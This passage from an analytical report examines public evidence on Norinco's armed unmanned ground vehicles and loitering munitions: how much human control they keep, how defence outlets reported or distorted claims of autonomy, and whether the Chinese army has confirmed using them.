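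The robot wolf has the clearest published rule on the operator's role. ARMSNET lists three modes: the operator controls everything, the wolf walks by itself while the operator controls the weapon, or the wolf patrols a programmed route and a person intervenes for "engagements". A person is involved in the shooting in all three. According to the same entry, the wolf's processor detects and tracks targets in real time, so the software could do much of the work before a shot. But the entry is anonymous, and China South was exhibiting the wolves until 2024, so this may not be Norinco's rule.

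### The loitering munitions of 2026

A person remotely aims and fires the machine gun on the tracked launcher at the 2026 show. Legal Daily, citing an unnamed presentation of the vehicle, reports that the loitering munitions "autonomously search for and attack" enemy targets.

The autonomy here is in the munitions, which would behave the same way in the air if they were launched from an ordinary remote-controlled vehicle or even a truck with a driver. A person presumably still decides to launch them and chooses the area. After that, the software would have to identify whether an object on the ground is a target, and a mistake could not be corrected unless an operator could call off the attack. Legal Daily doesn't report whether an operator can.

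It is harder for a person to approve each strike when many munitions are in the air. If twenty of the launcher's munitions found possible targets within the same minute, a single operator would have three seconds for each. An army could add operators, let the munitions circle while they wait, or limit them to an area with no civilians or friendly troops. It could also let them attack without approval, which is presumably what "autonomously" means here.

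Norinco described one of its loitering munitions more cautiously in 2024. Cheng told Huanqiu that the Feilong 60A combined reconnaissance, target designation, mission planning, precision strike and damage assessment, but did not claim that it chooses what to attack. It can share a launcher with the rockets of the SR5, a crewed rocket-artillery vehicle, and find targets for them.

### Working with crewed vehicles

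In a 2022 advertisement, Norinco offers manned-unmanned teaming at three levels. At the platform level, a tank such as the VT4 gets its own drones and ground robots, which let it see and hit targets farther away. At the weapon-system level, drones find targets for howitzers and rocket launchers. At the troop level, a whole unit receives uncrewed equipment and joins a single combat network. Norinco sells "integration kits" for connecting vehicles that an army already owns.

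The brigade system that Norinco presented at Zhuhai in 2024 was a version of the third level for foreign buyers. Its assault force mixed crewed tanks and infantry fighting vehicles with the VT5U and the VU-T10. According to Huanqiu, the VU-T10 could fight alongside the VT5U or alone, and would reduce casualties in street fighting and attacks on strongpoints. Huanqiu also reported that visitors to Norinco's command centre in the exhibition hall could follow a hands-on demonstration of "dispatch-style" strikes. Ride-hailing and delivery companies use the same Chinese term for assigning orders to drivers, so the network presumably assigns each target to a suitable weapon. An indoor demonstration can show how the software is supposed to work, but it cannot test whether real vehicles can exchange the data under fire.

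Wang Liyu imagined the small and heavy anti-tank vehicles of 2026 working as a team, which could also include a crewed tank. The small vehicle might scout ahead, find a modern battle tank and report it to a heavy vehicle, which would attack. Wang told Legal Daily that the heavy vehicle could also be an "information node" for the wider force, so it might pass the report on to a crewed VT4B. The VT4B's crew could check the target with their own drone and decide whether to attack as well.

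The VT4B's role is an inference, because Ben Chi did not mention these anti-tank vehicles when he spoke to CCTV News about the tank's networking. Very little of the sequence was visible in the official video or at the show.

| Link in the team | Who described it | What was visible |
|---|---|---|
| The small vehicle scouts ahead | Wang, in Legal Daily | The vehicle reversing into a parking space |
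| It sends information to the heavy vehicle | Wang, in Legal Daily | The vehicles parked side by side |
| The heavy vehicle attacks a battle tank | Wang, in Legal Daily | The vehicle and its weapons, with no firing reported |
| The VT4B shares data with uncrewed vehicles | Ben Chi, in CCTV News | The tank on display indoors |

Crewed and uncrewed vehicles drove in the same outdoor rehearsals, but they could have done so without exchanging data. Shi Hong, a military commentator, wrote in Global Times that China develops uncrewed platforms "to operate seamlessly alongside manned forces". His example on land was a person directing humanoid robots, which command robot dogs. He did not name the maker or report how much of this the robots did by themselves.

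The link between drones and artillery has the best evidence. According to Mandal, the July 2025 video of the VU-T10 firing also shows howitzers and rocket launchers hitting targets that drones had identified. Mandal doesn't report that the VU-T10 received a target from a drone or passed one to a crewed vehicle.

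## How did the defence press report the vehicles, and what has been confirmed?

Sharp Claw 1, a small tracked robot from 2014, is the only Norinco unmanned vehicle the Chinese army has publicly confirmed using. No measured test results for any of the vehicles seem to be public. The press has nevertheless given descriptions of Sharp Claw 1 that range from a remote-controlled scout to a killer robot, often because a word or two changed between articles.

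### What "autonomous" meant for Sharp Claw 1

The undated product text on Army Guide describes both driving and firing as "autonomous". Army Recognition, reporting from Zhuhai on 18 November 2014, used that word only for driving and called the firing "remote controlled".

The two texts are otherwise much alike, and both list multi-channel communication and several means of reconnaissance. They may be separate translations of the same Chinese brochure, in which case neither outlet copied the other and the difference arose in translation. Army Recognition's version makes more sense for a robot whose gun a soldier fires remotely.

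The robot became news abroad in April 2020, when Chinese state television featured it. Janes reported that Norinco "claims" the robot "can operate autonomously". This wording attributes the claim to Norinco but doesn't specify which function is autonomous, so a reader could think the claim covers the gun.

Global Times covered the same broadcast. Its report, which appears in DefenceTalk's *Robot Warriors Joins Chinese Military Arsenal* (2020), called the robot's accuracy in target practice "acceptable" and added that "the use of weapons still requires human control". Army Recognition's *Chinese army PLA inducts more combat UGVs* credits Global Times but says of the robot, "It is not autonomous: it still requires human control." This wording rules out a robot that drives itself while a soldier fires, which the Global Times sentence allowed, and it contradicts Army Recognition's own 2014 article.

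The headline of The National Interest's *China's Army Now Has Killer Robots* (17 April 2020) overstates the article. Campaigners use "killer robot" for a weapon that chooses and attacks targets without a human decision, which the article does not claim this robot can do. It attributes the claim of autonomy to the robot's developers and says it is unclear whether the gun would still need human control. DefenceTalk had posted an answer the day before, although it came from Chinese state television.

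That July, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *China developing armed unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) to deploy with fighting forces* (2020) warned that Americans had little assurance that potential enemies would keep a human in the loop. The worry is fair because outsiders can't inspect the robot's software, but it isn't evidence that the robot fires by itself.

By the end of 2021, the claim was appearing without attribution to Norinco. Aitken (2021), writing for Fox News, cited The National Interest for the statement that the robot "can also move on its own". Aitken also wrote that the Chinese army had acquired the vehicle as early as 2014, the year Norinco first exhibited it. Janes had found no date for its entry into service.

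Chinascope's *PLA Deployed Unmanned Ground Vehicles at the China-India Border*, a summary of an Epoch Times article published the day after Aitken's, has further errors. It suggests using the Sharp Claw as an "unmanned delivery truck", which is how Aitken described another company's robot, the Mule-200. It also gives the Mule-200 a "firing range" of 31 miles, which was the distance Aitken said it could drive.

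Army Recognition later published a data sheet that lists cameras for "autonomous mode operations" on Sharp Claw 1 and repeats the 2014 wording about autonomous driving and remote-controlled firing. The most likely reading is still that the robot can do some driving by itself and a soldier fires the gun, but none of these outlets reports seeing it drive itself. The improved 2018 version may be more capable, since The National Interest lists "machine vision" (software that interprets camera images) among its upgrades. It is not clear which version the army has.

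### How the outlets work

Janes is the most useful of the outlets because it usually marks its own inferences and estimates. Cranny-Evans, for example, wrote "may be" when inferring the operators' roles from the Lynx video. Mandal labelled the VU-T10's dimensions and its weight of about 12,000 kg as Janes estimates, but gave no margin of error. The estimated weight is a tonne more than the figure from the 2023 IDEX fair.

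Army Recognition covers more of the vehicles than Janes does, and in more detail, but its tone is often promotional. In 2014 it called Sharp Claw 1 "combat-ready" and "a technological breakthrough", and it repeated the sentence in its later data sheet. Army Recognition's *China Tests VU-T10 UGV Tank* has "autonomous fire support" in its headline, but the article describes a remotely operated vehicle. The outlet's reporting is better when its writers examine the hardware. For example, they counted the VT5U's cameras and doubted that its crew could fight from outside.

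Chinese state media depend heavily on Norinco's own staff as sources. *China releases OW5 laser anti-drone system target shooting footage* (Fan, 2025), a Global Times report on a Norinco demonstration, quotes only Ben Chi of Norinco. Ben said the laser could burn out a drone's circuits within seconds, but the article doesn't give the number of drones it fired at or hit. State media are not always boastful, though. Their description of Sharp Claw 1 as having "acceptable accuracy" is more modest than anything Army Recognition wrote about the robot.

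In the China News Service report of 2 December 2026, which Legal Daily carried, the observer Wang Liyu interpreted videos released by the Zhuhai organisers. Wang used the word "perhaps" (或) when explaining the antennas on the eight-wheeled drone carrier. The caution was justified, because antennas show that a vehicle uses radio, but their number and length don't reveal what each one does or how well the signals resist jamming. If a later article leaves out the "perhaps", Wang's guess will look like a specification. Wang was much less guarded about the carrier's off-road ability.

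### Sharp Claw 1 in the Chinese army

State television's military channel, CCTV 7, reported on 11 April 2020 that the army was using Sharp Claw 1. The army's Eastern Theatre Command, which is responsible for the area around Taiwan, reposted the report on Weibo two days later. Shephard Media's *PLA unsheathes its Sharp Claws* called Sharp Claw 1 the first such vehicle confirmed in Chinese service. Neither Shephard Media nor Janes could establish when the robot entered service or how many the army had. Janes also said the army had not named the units that would use it.

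The repost is good evidence that the army has the robot, since a theatre command should know what equipment its troops use. It is weaker evidence of routine use. The Global Times reported that the army was "in possession of" the robot, which would also be true if the army had bought a handful for trials.

In 2021, Srinjoy Chowdhury of the Indian television channel Times Now reported that China had moved 88 Sharp Claws into Tibet, 38 of them to the west, near the disputed border with India. The version republished by the Central Tibetan Administration, the Tibetan government in exile, gives no source for these figures. Aitken and Chinascope both credit Times Now, so their articles don't corroborate his report.

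Chowdhury also didn't specify which Sharp Claw he meant. He wrote that the unmanned vehicles in Tibet were there to carry troops, weapons and supplies. Sharp Claw 1 is far too small to carry troops, though Sharp Claw 2 could carry supplies. Army Recognition, citing the Daily Mail, nevertheless lists all 88 as Sharp Claw 1. The Tibet deployment is possible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that the army has the robot.

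The army has since shown other ground robots. CGTN's *China showcases Unmanned Combat Group in V-Day parade* (2025) described a formation of land vehicles for reconnaissance, assault, mine clearance and support of infantry squads. CGTN said they could work by remote control, move independently and operate in groups, but did not name their makers. A parade, like an arms fair, is a display, so it can't confirm that the vehicles move independently.

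Army Recognition has also reported on January 2026 footage of Chinese units testing the ZRY222, a rocket-armed ground robot. It cites an outside study that puts the robot's entry into service in 2024, but treats that date with caution. The report is evidence that Chinese soldiers are practising with armed ground robots, but not necessarily with Norinco's, because it is unclear whether Norinco made the ZRY222.

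### The VU-T10 firing footage

Norinco posted footage of the VU-T10 on 20 July 2025. According to Army Recognition, it shows the vehicle crossing rough ground and firing its cannon. The footage is the best public evidence that the vehicle can do both, but without results from Norinco, outsiders can't tell how far away the targets were or how well the vehicle works when an enemy jams its radio link.

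Altair's *Próby VU-T10* (2025), a Polish report published the following day, placed the trials in Inner Mongolia. Altair took the footage as a sign that Norinco was still working to bring the vehicle into service, and expected the vehicle to join mechanised infantry units.

Some of what the press called trials may have been a rehearsal or advance publicity for a sales event. On 21 July, the day after Norinco posted the footage, it held a live-fire show in Inner Mongolia. Zhao (2025), in *Advanced weapon systems make debut*, reported from the show that Norinco was "promoting a package" of weapons to customers. The footage and the show both included drones, laser weapons and air-defence missiles. Zhao does not mention the VU-T10, so it is unclear whether the vehicle took part in the show.

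Outlets disagree on some basic facts about the VU-T10, including when Norinco first showed it.

| Outlet | Weight | Drive | First shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shephard Media | 11 tonnes | Battery | Reported it at IDEX 2023 |
| Mandal | About 12 tonnes (Janes estimate) | – | – |
| Army Recognition | About 12 tonnes (citing Janes) | Electric | Zhuhai 2024 |
| Altair | About 12 tonnes | Hybrid of combustion engine and electric motor | Zhuhai 2021 |

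Army Recognition's date must be wrong, because the VU-T10 was already on Norinco's stand in Abu Dhabi in 2023. Altair could be right about 2021, but the other three outlets don't support it. The type of drive matters more to a buyer than the date, because a hybrid vehicle can refuel in the field, while a purely electric one has to recharge after Norinco's claimed four hours.

### Export orders, accidents and combat

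No foreign order for any of Norinco's unmanned ground vehicles seems to be public. Army Recognition wrote in 2025 that Norinco had announced no export contracts for the VU-T10, despite promoting its unmanned vehicles at fairs in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Altair also reported no known foreign customers. Army Recognition's data sheet for Sharp Claw 1 lists China as the only user. Some arms buyers keep their purchases quiet, so there may have been small sales, but a large export success would probably have become known after more than a decade of exhibitions.

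There are also no known public reports of accidents involving the vehicles. This is weak evidence that they are safe, because neither Norinco nor the Chinese army has much reason to publicise an accident.

No known report describes the vehicles in combat. Morris and Gao (2025), in *PLA Watch*, a newsletter of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describe Norinco's systems as part of an effort to export "battlefield-tested" unmanned weapons. They don't name a battle, and in the same passage they claim more modestly that Norinco's approach reflects lessons from other countries' recent wars.

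Combat can expose faults that an exhibition would not. The National Interest noted that Russia's Uran-9, a robot tank heavily armed with guns and missiles, had numerous problems when it was deployed in Syria. The VU-T10 is a similar weapon and could have similar problems, but it has had no comparable public test.

### Military capability or sales material?

Chinese commentators tend to treat the exhibits as evidence of what the army can do. Shi Hong wrote in Global Times that the 2026 Zhuhai show, together with the defence industry's technology, offered a "panoramic view of the PLA's operational capabilities". There is some support for this view, as Sharp Claw 1 went from its first exhibition to confirmed army use in less than five and a half years.

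The robot wolves, then a China South product, went from arms fair to army exercise faster. China South showed them at Zhuhai in November 2024, and Morris and Gao report that the army's 76th Group Army used them alongside infantry in a televised exercise on 13 July 2025. An exhibit can clearly be close to army use, so not all of them are mock-ups for foreign visitors.

But Shi was writing about the whole show, including fighter jets, warships and the army's own indoor area. Chinese reporters, as well as foreign observers, treat many of the ground vehicles as goods for export. Fan called the unmanned systems at Norinco's 2025 demonstration "trade-oriented", and Legal Daily used a similar Chinese term for the unmanned vehicles in the 2026 videos.

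Sales material can still be accurate. A government would probably ask for a trial before buying an 11-tonne armed robot, and Norinco could lose the order if it had badly exaggerated the vehicle's speed or gun calibre, which are easy to measure. A trial is a weaker check on vague claims such as "autonomous or semi-autonomous navigation", which a vehicle could satisfy by following a marked track.

According to Morris and Gao, some Chinese military writers consider energy supply, motion control and the reliability of AI software unsolved problems for humanoid robots. Wheels and tracks make motion control easier, but a vehicle like the VU-T10 still needs enough energy for a long mission and, if it drives itself, software that its crew can trust.

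The evidence currently better supports the sales interpretation for the VU-T10 and the newer vehicles. Norinco has exhibited the VU-T10 since at least 2023 and filmed it firing, but the Chinese army has not confirmed that it uses the vehicle, although it did confirm this for Sharp Claw 1.
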